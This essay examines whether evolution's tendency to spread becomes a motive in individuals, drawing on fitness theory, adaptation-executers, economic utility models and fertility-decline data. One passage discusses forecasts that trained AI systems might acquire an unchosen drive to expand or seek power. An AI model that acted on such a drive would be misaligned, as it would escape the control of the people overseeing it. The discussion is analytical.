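# Does Evolution's Push to Spread Carry Over to Individuals and to Engineered Minds?

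## Natural selection, fitness and what organisms want

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because the individuals that carry them leave more descendants than others do. Every living thing comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced, yet reproducing is often not what humans want most. They invented contraception and use it to have fewer children than they could. Some also talk of settling the stars. When the rocket company SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it gave as part of its mission "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026).

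The use of contraception suggests that people do not share evolution's push to spread, but talk of spreading to the stars suggests that they do. To choose between these readings, we need to be clear about what natural selection does and what people mean when they say that evolution "wants" something.

### How a trait spreads

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, none of which concerns what any individual wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes his 1978 version: individuals within a species differ in body and behaviour; offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations. When all three conditions hold, the variants that leave more offspring will usually become more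 common.

Darwin's own illustration was a population of wolves in which the longer-legged run faster, catch more prey and so starve less often. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that every wolf carries two copies of some gene, and that one version of the gene, A, lengthens the legs a little. For every 100 surviving young that wolves without A leave, let the same number of wolves with one copy of A leave 105, and wolves with two copies 110. Write p for the share of all copies of the gene that are A, and q for the remaining share. Write w₀, w₁ and w₂ for the fitness of wolves with no, one and two copies of A (here 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10). The encyclopedia gives a standard formula for the share of A in the next generation, p′:

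p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

The denominator is the total contribution of all the wolves. The numerator is the part of that total that carries A, which is everything from wolves with two copies of A and half of what comes from wolves with one.

If A starts at 1 percent, the formula gives 1.05 percent one generation later, a change too small for anyone watching the wolves to notice. With repeated application, A passes 50 percent after about 95 generations and 99 percent after a little over 190. This doesn't require any wolf to want longer legs or more pups than its neighbours. The formula leaves out luck, which matters a good deal in small populations. It also doesn't always lead to A replacing the other version of the gene. If wolves with a single copy of A did best, both versions would persist.

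### Fitness, inclusive fitness and adaptation

Fitness is an individual's expected success, relative to rivals, in leaving copies of its heritable traits in later generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology take fitness to be a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and a very fit wolf may be killed by a falling tree before it breeds. If fitness meant the number of offspring an animal actually leaves, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Critics have long made this complaint against Darwin's theory, and biologists have often invited it by defining fitness as the actual number of offspring.

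The dispositional reading avoids that complaint, but no single formula seems to capture the disposition in every circumstance. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose them all, so a larger brood is not always fitter. Variation from year to year also matters. A line that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years, while a line whose members leave one offspring each in the first year and three in the second grows only threefold, although both average two offspring per member each year.

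Individuals can also pass on their heritable traits through relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton included this in a broader measure, inclusive fitness, and *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) quotes his method for calculating it. Hamilton starts with the number of adult offspring an individual produces. He subtracts those due to help from others and adds back those lost to harm from others. He then adds the individual's own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by the individual's relatedness to that neighbour (usually one half for full siblings).

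Hamilton's rule applies the same accounting to a trait. Selection favours the trait when rb − c > 0, where c is the fitness the actor loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring, which lets its full sister raise three more. Then ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, so a disposition to help in this way can spread. In an insect colony, the larvae count toward the inclusive fitness of the workers who rear them, not that of the queen who laid the eggs. A worker that never reproduces can therefore have high inclusive fitness. Similarly, childlessness alone does not make a person an anomaly for evolutionary theory, because that also depends on how much the person's relatives gain.

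Critics object that the measure makes strict sense only if the effects of different individuals simply add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true in real populations. Birch accepts this but defends the measure as a good approximation where selection is weak. Both sides accept that selection through relatives occurs.

An adaptation is a trait that spread or persisted because it helped its bearers to reproduce, directly or through kin. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) argues that natural selection makes organisms look designed to maximize their fitness, or their inclusive fitness when relatives interact. He does not claim that they succeed, because mutation and chance keep interfering. He calls the idea that organisms are optimal in every respect a caricature that observation easily refutes.

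Biologists still get useful predictions by working out what an optimal animal would do and comparing that with what the real animal does. A large mismatch usually means they have overlooked something about the animal's life. This is a strong argument for the method, but it isn't evidence that the animal does the calculation.

### Two kinds of "why"

In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Mayr (1961) gave four reasons why a warbler at a summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August, and held that all were equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, the warbler has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain cues. The shortening days had made it ready to leave. And on that day a mass of cold air arrived with northerly winds.

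Mayr called the day length, the weather and the bird's physiological response to them the proximate causes of the migration. He called the winter food shortage and the inherited disposition its ultimate causes, which worked through many thousands of generations of selection. The two kinds do not compete, and a full account needs both. Mayr thought that biologists had wasted much effort by missing this. His example was the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who contrasted the view that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land with the finding that feeding them thyroid gland makes them grow legs before they could live there. The finding shows what triggers the growth, but not why frogs have a body that responds to thyroid in this way.

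Two years later Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, split each half of the distinction in two, as Nesse (2018) describes in *Tinbergen's four questions*. The proximate questions are how a mechanism works and how it develops in the individual. The evolutionary questions are what history a trait has and how it affects fitness. For the warbler, the four questions are how its body registers day length, how a nestling develops that response, which ancestors migrated, and how the birds that left in time fared compared with those that stayed.

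In the sense that matters for motives, an ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured a behaviour, and a proximate explanation gives the mechanism or motive that produces it now. *More on how and why*, a 2013 reply to critics, lists biologists who use "ultimate" for a trait's function and others who use it for its history. It recommends dropping the term but keeping the distinctions between cause, function and history. Nesse notes that Mayr himself later preferred "evolutionary explanations". *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* examines a dispute over human cooperation in which even the opposing camps agree that the two kinds of explanation should not be confused.

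Motives, then, are proximate causes. The warbler leaves in August, while there are still insects to eat, and Mayr's account doesn't require it to foresee winter. An ultimate explanation can be correct without identifying the bird's motive, because many different mechanisms would have taken it south in time.

### What "evolution wants" stands for

Darwin faced this confusion early, when critics objected that "selection" implied a conscious choice, or that he had made natural selection into a kind of deity. In a passage he added to *On the Origin of Species* in 1861 (reproduced by Darwin Online), he conceded that the term, taken literally, was "a misnomer". But he noted that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements without supposing that an acid chooses anything. He used "Nature" to mean only the combined action and product of many natural laws.

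Mayr drew the line more sharply: "The development or behavior of an individual is purposive, natural selection is definitely not." A bird that avoids a predator acts purposefully, he argued, because it carries an inherited program, in roughly the sense in which a computer does. The program may leave much to learning. A young goose will follow the first moving thing it meets, whereas a young cowbird reared by sparrows seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one. A historical process carries no such program and cannot act for a purpose. (On the same page Mayr also writes that natural selection "does its best" to favour behaviour that increases fitness, which shows how hard the habit is to break.)

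The shorthand stands for a long series of births and deaths. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, describes "Evolution did it" as a compressed way of saying that one ancestor with a certain trait reproduced, then another, and so on for thousands of generations. To say that evolution "wants" warblers to migrate is to say that warblers with the habit left more descendants than warblers without it. The phrase misleads if taken more literally. Gardner describes a population in which selfish individuals out-reproduce their neighbours while making life worse for everyone. Selfishness spreads while the population's average fitness falls, which is not what we would expect if evolution wanted the population to flourish.

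Darwinians disagree about whether organisms really have purposes. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, finds three positions among them. The first, which he attributes to Mayr among others, is that talk of organisms' purposes is a mistake and should be replaced by talk of causes. The second is that such talk is a convenient fiction worth keeping. The third, which he attributes to Gardner and the theorist Alan Grafen, is that organisms really do have a goal, fitness, and that Darwin discovered it. Woodford rejects the idea that reproduction is the ultimate aim of an organism's life.

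Even if the third group is right, organisms need not want to spread. The goal in question is a principle that explains how a bird's wings, gut and sense of season fit together, and a bird could be organized around that goal without having anything in its brain that represents descendants. Woodford also leaves aside creatures with more developed minds, including humans, whose intentions may need separate treatment. What a person wants remains a question about that person's psychology, whichever view of natural purpose is correct.

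### Lineages, individuals and built minds

Writers on this subject often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether a population or lineage spreads, whether its members want it to spread or want to spread themselves, and whether an engineered mind would want to spread.

A population or lineage has an expansion tendency if it spreads, whatever its members want. An expansion drive is a motive in an individual mind to spread, to multiply, or to acquire ever more territory or resources. Dandelions have the tendency but not the drive, because they have no minds. A man who longs to found a dynasty has the drive even if he dies without children. Since either can occur without the other, evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the other, and anyone who infers one from the other has to explain the link.

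Even ambitions about space are harder to classify than they look. In an epigraph to the SpaceX filing, which Fortune (2026) quoted in a separate report, the company's head, Elon Musk, writes that he cannot think of "anything more exciting than going out there and being among the stars". That is a wish for excitement and for a hopeful future. It would serve an expansion tendency very well if enough people acted on it, but neither descendants nor territory is its stated object. (A prospectus also exists to sell shares, so it is weak evidence of anyone's motives.)

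Mayr's doubts about prediction are another reason for caution in inferring motives from natural selection. He thought the theory explained the past with considerable precision but predicted very little, and that probably nothing in biology was less predictable than the future course of evolution. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured reproduction in our ancestors would have had trouble predicting contraception or rockets.

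The question about engineered minds comes from people who try to forecast what advanced AI systems will do. Some of them predict AI's goals from ours: selection gave humans desires that nobody chose, and training, which also adjusts a system according to its results, might do the same to a machine. Others reply that only evolved creatures want power, because only they descend from the winners of a long competition, and that a machine without such a past would have no reason to want it. The prediction that machines will be expansionist because humans are depends on humans having a drive to expand, rather than other desires that happened to make them numerous. The reply holds only if selection is the only way a mind could acquire such a drive.

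## Why selection builds motives that do not aim at fitness

A taste for sugar helped our ancestors reproduce, but it only makes people want sugar. Like hunger and lust, it is a proxy motive, a desire that promoted fitness in past environments without aiming at it. Selection would probably produce a collection of such desires more easily than a single wish to leave descendants.

### How a taste spreads

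Suppose some of our fruit-eating ancestors enjoyed sweetness more than others, partly for genetic reasons. Ripe fruit is sweet and rich in energy, which was often scarce. The ancestors who liked sweetness more ate more ripe fruit, starved less often and left slightly more surviving young. Their liking spread in the same way as longer legs among Darwin's wolves, without any ancestor needing to connect eating fruit with having descendants.

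The anthropologist Symons (1990) explains in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that claiming selection produced a preference assumes that the preference was heritable and that those who had it left more descendants because of the preference itself, not because of something that happened to accompany it. Selection can also tune a creature only to features that it could detect and that reliably accompanied what mattered for reproduction. Our ancestors could not detect calories as such, so they could evolve a liking only for sensations that usually came with calories.

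Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to circuits that reinforce behaviour. The taste bud doesn't obtain food itself, but it makes the eater want more food like the last mouthful, so the desire is one step further from reproduction than the sensor is.

Donald Campbell, who founded the study of knowledge as a product of evolution, called mechanisms that stand in for natural selection "vicarious selectors". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains the idea with a bitter berry. Natural selection would eventually remove animals that eat poisonous fruit, but an animal that dislikes bitterness spits the berry out and lives. Its disgust eliminates the harmful action, whereas natural selection would have eliminated the animal. This substitute is imperfect because it responds to bitterness rather than poison, so the animal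 will reject a harmless bitter leaf and accept a tasteless toxin.

Pregnancy sickness may work in the same way. Symons reports a proposal by the biologist Margie Profet that nausea in the first three months, when the embryo's organs form, keeps the mother away from plant and bacterial toxins by making pungent and bitter things repulsive. If Profet is right, a woman protects her embryo by avoiding foods that have begun to disgust her, whatever she knows about embryos. (Symons regarded it as an open question whether pregnancy sickness occurs in every culture.)

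### Adaptation-executers

Generalizing from cases like these, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers. An adaptation-executer acts on the dispositions that selection gave it, whereas a fitness-maximizer would work out what best served its fitness and do that. Selection acted on our ancestors and left us with mechanisms that produce our behaviour when present circumstances trigger them, but it cannot adjust what a particular person does on a particular occasion.

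Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers will ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism, if any, makes people like salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene. They accept that some of our mechanisms pursue goals, but expect the goals to be things like staying warm or protecting one's infant.

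The difference matters most when surroundings change. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) discusses Israeli kibbutzim that raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. These children grew up with little sexual interest in one another. The proposed explanation is a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in early childhood companions. Among hunter-gatherers those companions were often siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz, growing up together triggered the same mechanism even though the children were not related. A researcher who assumed that people maximize fitness would have to look for some hidden advantage in avoiding suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides consider the avoidance's current effect on fitness irrelevant to why it happens.

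Yudkowsky's 2007 essay made the thesis familiar outside anthropology by applying it to sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago these were scarce and essential, and a taste for them led people to what they most lacked. Ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate, but the taste has not changed. He compares the taste to a Phillips screwdriver, which was designed to turn screws but does not change shape to fit a flat-head one. Yudkowsky also denies that people today do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer band. Nobody calculates what that would be, and much of what people do now, such as eating chocolate, had no counterpart then.

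None of this rules out an expansion drive. Selection could have favoured an appetite for land, status or followers in the same way as an appetite for sugar, provided that people who had it left more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides suggest something similar in a footnote on war. They argue that ancestral groups often competed for a fixed stock of resources, so that one side's gain was the other's loss. They think modern leaders still tend to see conflicts this way, even though trade would bring in far more than conquest and almost every ruling elite already has the means to raise children. The footnote offers little evidence for this speculation about the causes of war. On their account, though, an evolved motive for conquest would respond to signs of rivalry and scarcity, and could persist long after conquest had stopped being advantageous.

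### Why a desire for fitness would be hard to evolve

One reason selection builds motives such as a taste for sugar, rather than a single desire for fitness, is that feedback about fitness comes too late. A person tastes sweetness immediately, but a meal's effect on the number of their grandchildren takes decades to appear, and by then countless other events have affected that number too. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) point out in *Information, evolution and utility* that nobody could learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births quickly enough for the lesson to be useful. They cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 percent of the time, so learning the value of sex from its results would also take a long time.

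Fitness is also hard to specify genetically as a goal. A small mutation can make carrots taste slightly better, and selection can favour or remove it without the animal representing why carrots are good. A brain that pursued fitness directly would need the concept of a descendant, a way to weight relatives, and a theory of how everything from vitamin A to friendship affects fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this with language, where people do seem to start life with some built-in knowledge. A basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

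Calculation also has drawbacks. Human brains use an unusual amount of energy, infants' large heads make childbirth dangerous, and children need years of care while their brains develop. An animal that worked out the reproductive consequences of every mouthful would face more of these problems, and would often lose food to competitors while it was still calculating.

In an invented example, a forager repeatedly chooses between two foods, one of which is better for it. It would raise one offspring if it always chose wrongly and three if it always chose rightly, so its expected number is 1 + 2a, where a is the share of choices it gets right. Some foragers, the tasters, always take the sweeter food. Others, the calculators, try to work out which food will lead to more descendants. Calculators are right 70 percent of the time in any environment, but the upkeep of their larger brains lowers their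 expected number of offspring by 0.2.

| | Sweeter food is the better one | Tasters' offspring | Calculators' offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old environment | 90% of the time | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| New environment | 30% of the time | 1.6 | 2.2 |

In the old environment the tasters win easily, although they understand nothing. They lose when sweet food becomes cheap and mostly bad for them. The break-even point is 60 percent, so a taste can be a worse guide than calculation and still win if it uses few enough resources.

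Even in the new environment, the tasters would not disappear quickly. If one forager in a million were a calculator and each type bred true, it would take about 43 human generations, or roughly a thousand years, for calculators to become half the population. The example also assumes that calculators already exist. A calculating brain would need many genes working together, whereas changing the strength of a taste may need only one gene.

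These reasons to expect proxies do not show that a desire for fitness is impossible. Tooby and Cosmides go further and hold that probably no computational system could contain a goal such as "have as many offspring as possible". Symons agrees, and likens a mind governed by such a rule to a chess program that consists only of the instruction "win". The comparison shows that the instruction is useless alone, because a program also needs ways to find and judge moves. But working chess programs do contain a definition of winning, along with much else. A person can likewise decide to have as many children as possible and pursue that goal with ordinary human abilities. The safer conclusion is that the goal could not be effective without many subsidiary dispositions, and that once those were in place, there was less selection pressure to add the goal.

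### Why economists' ideal agents enjoy food

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the individual values it. Several economists have asked why evolution did not produce a utility function that counts only offspring.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) asks why creatures have utility functions when selection could have fixed their behaviour directly. He considers a bandit problem, in which an individual chooses repeatedly among gambles with unknown odds. A fixed habit does badly if the odds change from place to place. An individual whose utility reflects the rate at which each option yields expected offspring can adapt quickly to any odds, using a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probability. Samuelson and Swinkels describe how this leads to a liking for food. Offspring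 are too few to learn from, but meals are frequent, so an individual that gets utility from nutrients learns sooner which local foods are worth eating.

Vromen (2003) objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's scenarios leave out several relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

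Samuelson and Swinkels give a different reason, which is that individuals misjudge causes. In their model an animal can accept or refuse an opportunity, such as eating some food. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it refuses. It has only imperfect evidence about both, from which it forms an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. Let survival to reproduce be worth one unit of utility to the animal, and let eating be worth y in itself. The animal then eats whenever

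y + δ > 0

If y is zero, the animal values food only as a means. This is the best arrangement when the animal reads its evidence correctly, because a liking for food would then only lead it into mistakes. If it misreads the evidence, the best y is the one that satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

In words, the pleasure of eating should leave the animal undecided exactly when the evidence, properly read, makes the two choices equally good.

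In one of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The chance of surviving without the food, q, is always one third, but the animal's estimate of q is random, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best value of y, the liking for food, is one third. With no liking, the animal eats whenever p exceeds its estimate of q, and it succeeds half the time. With the best liking it succeeds about 52.5 percent of the time, while an animal that knew the true q would reach about 55.6 percent. The liking recovers a little under half of the success lost through not knowing q, even though the animal's estimate of q is no better.

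On this account, the strength of a desire corrects an error, so it need not match the importance of the thing desired. Courtship need not be pleasant in itself if an animal enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Since errors differ between situations, desires should too. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are harder to resist in a bowl on the table than in the pantry. Odd, inconsistent appetites can therefore be part of a good design for a creature with limited understanding, and need not result from the shift to modern life.

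In a preliminary draft, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) distinguish information gained through evolution from information only the individual can have. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, and it would take a lot of effort, to no purpose, for each individual to learn this again. But only the individual can know where today's food is. If the utility function reflects the first kind of information and the individual uses the second to maximize utility, then under the paper's assumptions the individual chooses as well as anyone with both kinds could. Rayo and Robson find it unrealistic to suppose instead that humans are born knowing the facts of nutrition, or that they are automatons with a fixed response to every circumstance.

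These models explain why creatures value food and sex for their own sake, but they do not show that creatures place no value on offspring. The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model still gets utility from reproductive success. The simplest utility function that Rayo and Robson derive is offspring plus a bonus for certain actions, so an individual with this function values offspring but would give up some expected offspring for more food. Whether humans also want descendants for their own sake is an empirical question that these models do not settle.

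People may enjoy satisfying a proxy motive less than they expected, since psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this gap between expected and actual enjoyment may solve an evolutionary design problem, which is how to make present pleasures depend on past experience without distorting plans for the future.

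### The case for flexible maximizers

Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people's behaviour responds to their circumstances, give fitness a larger role. The biologist Richard Alexander conceded in 1979 that culture does not track the interests of the genes precisely, but he argued, in a passage Symons quotes, that over history it had tracked them much more closely than we might have imagined. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, could produce the variety of social systems within a species when applied to different conditions.

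Much of their evidence compares how many children people have under different practices. Napoleon Chagnon found that Yanomamö men who had killed had more children, on average, than men of the same age who had not. Crook and Crook studied Tibetan polyandry, in which several men share a wife, and concluded that it promoted fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans had faced. William Irons did similar work among the Yomut, and Paul Turke among the people of Ifaluk. Turke also argued that consciousness evolved to help people deal with the new social conditions that culture has long created, by letting them imagine possible courses of action. If so, people may be able to cope with a new environment by thinking about it.

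The two camps agree more about conscious motives than their rhetoric suggests. Symons notes that his opponents vehemently denied that people consciously strive to maximize fitness. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* cites Irons to support its claim that fitness cannot be a represented goal, though it lists Alexander and Turke as holding somewhat contrary views. The camps disagree mainly about what explains behaviour that does promote fitness.

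Tooby and Cosmides reply that flexible behaviour can come from a fixed rule. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* typically begins life as a female and becomes male when it is the largest fish in its group. The change is well timed, but the fish needs only a rule about size. Similarly, foraging animals often leave a patch of food at about the optimal time, when their rate of gain falls to the average for the surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides treat such a match as something to explain. The explanation has to cover how the animal estimates the average and why that method worked in the past.

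Symons adds that counting children reveals little about the mind. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would study vision or fear by measuring that difference. An adaptation can also correlate with having fewer offspring. If fever is an adaptation against infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest young, because they were the sickest. On this view, Chagnon's result fits too many theories of male psychology to support any one of them.

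Some behaviour is also hard to see as near-optimal. Symons cites a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, some of whom would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back for enough tobacco and cannabis to last about twelve hours. Smoking damaged their health, and men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, even though wealthier Efe men were more likely to obtain wives. Turke replies to such cases that we may have overlooked some disadvantage of the alternative. That is a fair warning about any single case, but a researcher who gives this reply in every case can never discover that a behaviour is harmful.

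The growth of the human population looks like better evidence for the behavioural ecologists. The population rose from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before 1990, so people must on average have behaved in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides answer that better food production and public health could account for the whole increase, since a few very successful activities can hide the failure of many others. They are right, but farming and medicine are products of human reasoning, and their success suggests that creatures with proxy motives and general intelligence can thrive far outside the conditions that shaped them.

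Cases where an old cue and present fitness favour different behaviour would settle whether people's motives aim at fitness. In the kibbutz and among the Efe smokers, behaviour seems to have followed the cue. The decline of birth rates in rich societies is a much larger test of the same kind.

### One system, two descriptions?

Both sides may be right. A chess computer plays to win by executing instructions, and organisms may likewise maximize fitness by executing adaptations. If so, the dispute confuses why organisms behave as they do with how they do it.

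Robson shows that if a rule of behaviour is evolutionarily optimal for every possible set of odds, an animal that follows it must act exactly as though it had the utility function he describes. This is true even if nothing in the animal corresponds to that function.

Real tastes are not optimal in every environment. *Adaptation Executors*, by Yudkowsky and Grognor, considers people whose diet contains too many calories and too few micronutrients. If taste buds worked to maximize fitness, these people would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. For most people, cheeseburgers still taste good, as we would expect if taste buds execute an adaptation to scarcity.

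An expectation should respond to evidence, and tastes mostly do not. Someone who takes a medicine only because it works will stop wanting it on learning that it is useless. Someone who reads that sugar is harmful may decide to eat less of it, but the next biscuit will taste as sweet as the last. This is a problem for the view that organisms maximize *expected* fitness, with expectations that come from the ancestral past. On that view, a cheeseburger tastes good because the body still "expects" famine. If "expectation" covers states that no evidence can change, the theory fits anything an evolved creature might do and no longer predicts what it will want.

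## Birth control: what it shows about evolved motives

The usual evidence that humans do not share evolution's push to spread is that they use contraception. The argument has three steps:

1. Contraception allows people to have sex without having children.
2. People who can get contraception adopt it, and go on having sex.
3. So what people wanted all along was sex, not reproduction.

Using contraception shows that people want sex even when they don't want a baby, but it doesn't show that they never want children. A couple who want two children and want to keep having sex for thirty years will use contraception for most of that time. Even a perfect fitness-maximizer might use it, if having fewer children let it raise each of them better and so have more grandchildren.

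The reasoning in step 3 would give the opposite result for fertility treatment, which allows people to have children without sex. *Current global status of male reproductive health*, a 2024 review, describes the growth of the assisted conception industry as exponential. By that reasoning, the industry's customers must have wanted reproduction all along and not sex, but presumably most of them want both.

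A more careful version of the argument is based on how many children people choose to have. If people's overriding aim were to leave as many descendants as possible, those who could control their fertility would choose the family size that achieved this, and demographers can test whether they do.

### Families shrank before the pill

People limited their families through abstinence, withdrawal, prolonged breastfeeding, abortion and infanticide long before the contraceptive pill. Infanticide is especially a problem for the claim that people only ever wanted sex, because a human newborn needs years of care and can die from neglect alone. Ancestors who enjoyed sex but took no interest in their babies would have left few descendants, so selection must have favoured some attachment to children as well as lust.

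Family size also began to fall too early for the pill to explain the decline. Demographers use the term demographic transition for this decline and the fall in death rates that usually precedes it. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, the first phase in most European countries began in the later nineteenth century and lasted until around 1970. Over such a transition, family size typically falls from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. Couples could limit their families without new technology. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* describes parents, often shorter and probably poorer than their neighbours, who did so by having no more children after a certain point. Their children grew up taller, on average, than other children.

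If people wanted smaller families before they had good contraceptives, we need to know why. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) compares several evolutionary explanations for falling birth rates. One, called adaptive lag, is close to the usual argument from contraception. It holds that selection never equipped people to choose the best family size, and that modern contraception then cut the link between sex and births. Another, from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, focuses on parents' investment in their children's skills. In a wage economy, parents can spend almost without limit on education, and each extra child leaves less for the others.

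Kaplan's explanation fits the timing better. It still treats low fertility as bad for fitness, but attributes it less to lust than to two other proxy motives, the desire for status and the desire to see one's children do well.

The decline has since spread to most of the world. The world average was 2.52 births per woman in 2010–15, according to United Nations estimates used in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018). A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) used surveys of women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60 percent of the world's births. Women born later had fewer children by age 30 in all but two of the countries. In India, the same was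 true in each of 16 groups of women, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town.

### Status brings sex but not children

In most animals, we would expect the individuals with the most resources to have the most young. But Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed evidence that modern urban humans with more wealth, more success and higher measured aptitudes generally had fewer children. He found a positive relationship only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility. Sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, most often cited this same group in support of their theory. Vining called the mismatch the central theoretical problem of sociobiology.

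The pattern seems to come with the demographic transition. The economist Tom Vogl finds that higher-skill parents had more children than others before the transition, and fewer once it began.

The inverse relationship Vining found between aptitude and fertility does not hold everywhere. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* uses 18 cohorts of military conscripts and compares brothers, which removes many differences in family background. Men in the lowest category of cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while men in the highest category had 0.14 more. This offers Vining's opponents little support, however, because 0.14 children is a small gain for such a large advantage in ability.

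Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, examined how status affected sex and reproduction separately in a sample of French Canadian men. The study's abstract, which *Commentators Wanted on Reproductive Success* circulated before the study was published, reports that a man's status had no correlation with his number of children, even with a better measure of male fertility than researchers commonly used. But status accounted for as much as 62 percent of the variation in mating success, similar to the effect found in many traditional societies.

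High-status men still seem to have more sex, which in the past would have given them more children but no longer does. This evidence is limited because research on mating has to rely largely on what people report about their sex lives, and "as much as 62 percent" is an upper figure. It also doesn't establish whose motives kept the number of children down, since a man's partners influence that too.

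### Do small families pay off later?

Having fewer children can leave a person with more surviving descendants. If a woman has ten babies and loses seven, for example, she raises fewer adults than a woman who has six and loses two. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found a trade-off between the number of children and their later success in church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In conditions like those, a moderate number of children might be the best choice even for someone who cared only about descendants.

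Some evolutionary anthropologists have extended this argument to modern families. Few children die in rich countries now, so the benefit of a small family would have to come from something other than survival. Children with fewer siblings inherit more and get a better education. If that advantage passes down the generations, small families might eventually have more descendants than large ones.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with Swedish records. They took 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and traced their descendants through national registers to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children these people's parents had had and the household's social position.

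People whose parents had one or two children got school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people whose parents had seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university, and they earned more. The benefits of a small family were largest among families that were already well off, and some of them lasted, in weaker form, to the parents' great-grandchildren.

Smaller families did not lead to more descendants. The more children people in the cohort had, the more grandchildren and great-grandchildren they had, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The line did not flatten or bend downwards among the largest families, as it would have if a moderate family had been best in the long run. People in the cohort averaged 1.7 children each, far below the number that would have given them the most descendants.

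Many great-grandchildren had not yet been born in 2009, so Goodman and colleagues also estimated each original cohort member's long-term fitness. They multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, then added up the results. A granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children, for example, would add ¼ × 1.6 = 0.4. The correlation between this total and the cohort member's own number of children was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

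In one cohort, people from higher-status homes had more children than people from lower-status ones, mainly because poorer men were more often childless. This is weak evidence against Vining, because the cohort had most of its children in the 1940s and 1950s, during the period Vining had called exceptional. The advantage was gone in the next generation.

The study covers only people from one part of one country, and Bolund (2017) discusses it alongside conflicting results from other populations. It counts descendants but not help given to other relatives, so it measures only part of inclusive fitness. People who have many children may also differ in other ways, such as health, that help their descendants have children, which could exaggerate the benefit of a large family. But having one or two children would leave more descendants only if this bias were hiding a large penalty for having many,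 and nothing in the data suggests one.

I take this to be much better evidence than contraception alone.

People who used birth control to have one or two children did well in status and schooling, but gave up descendants to do so. We would expect this if people wanted success for themselves and their children, and if such success had led to surviving offspring in the past.

### Wanting children and wanting genes to spread

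Many people want children for their own sake and go to great trouble to have them. According to this objection, selection gave humans several desires, including one for children, and people still pursue all of them, though modern life has changed how much weight each one gets.

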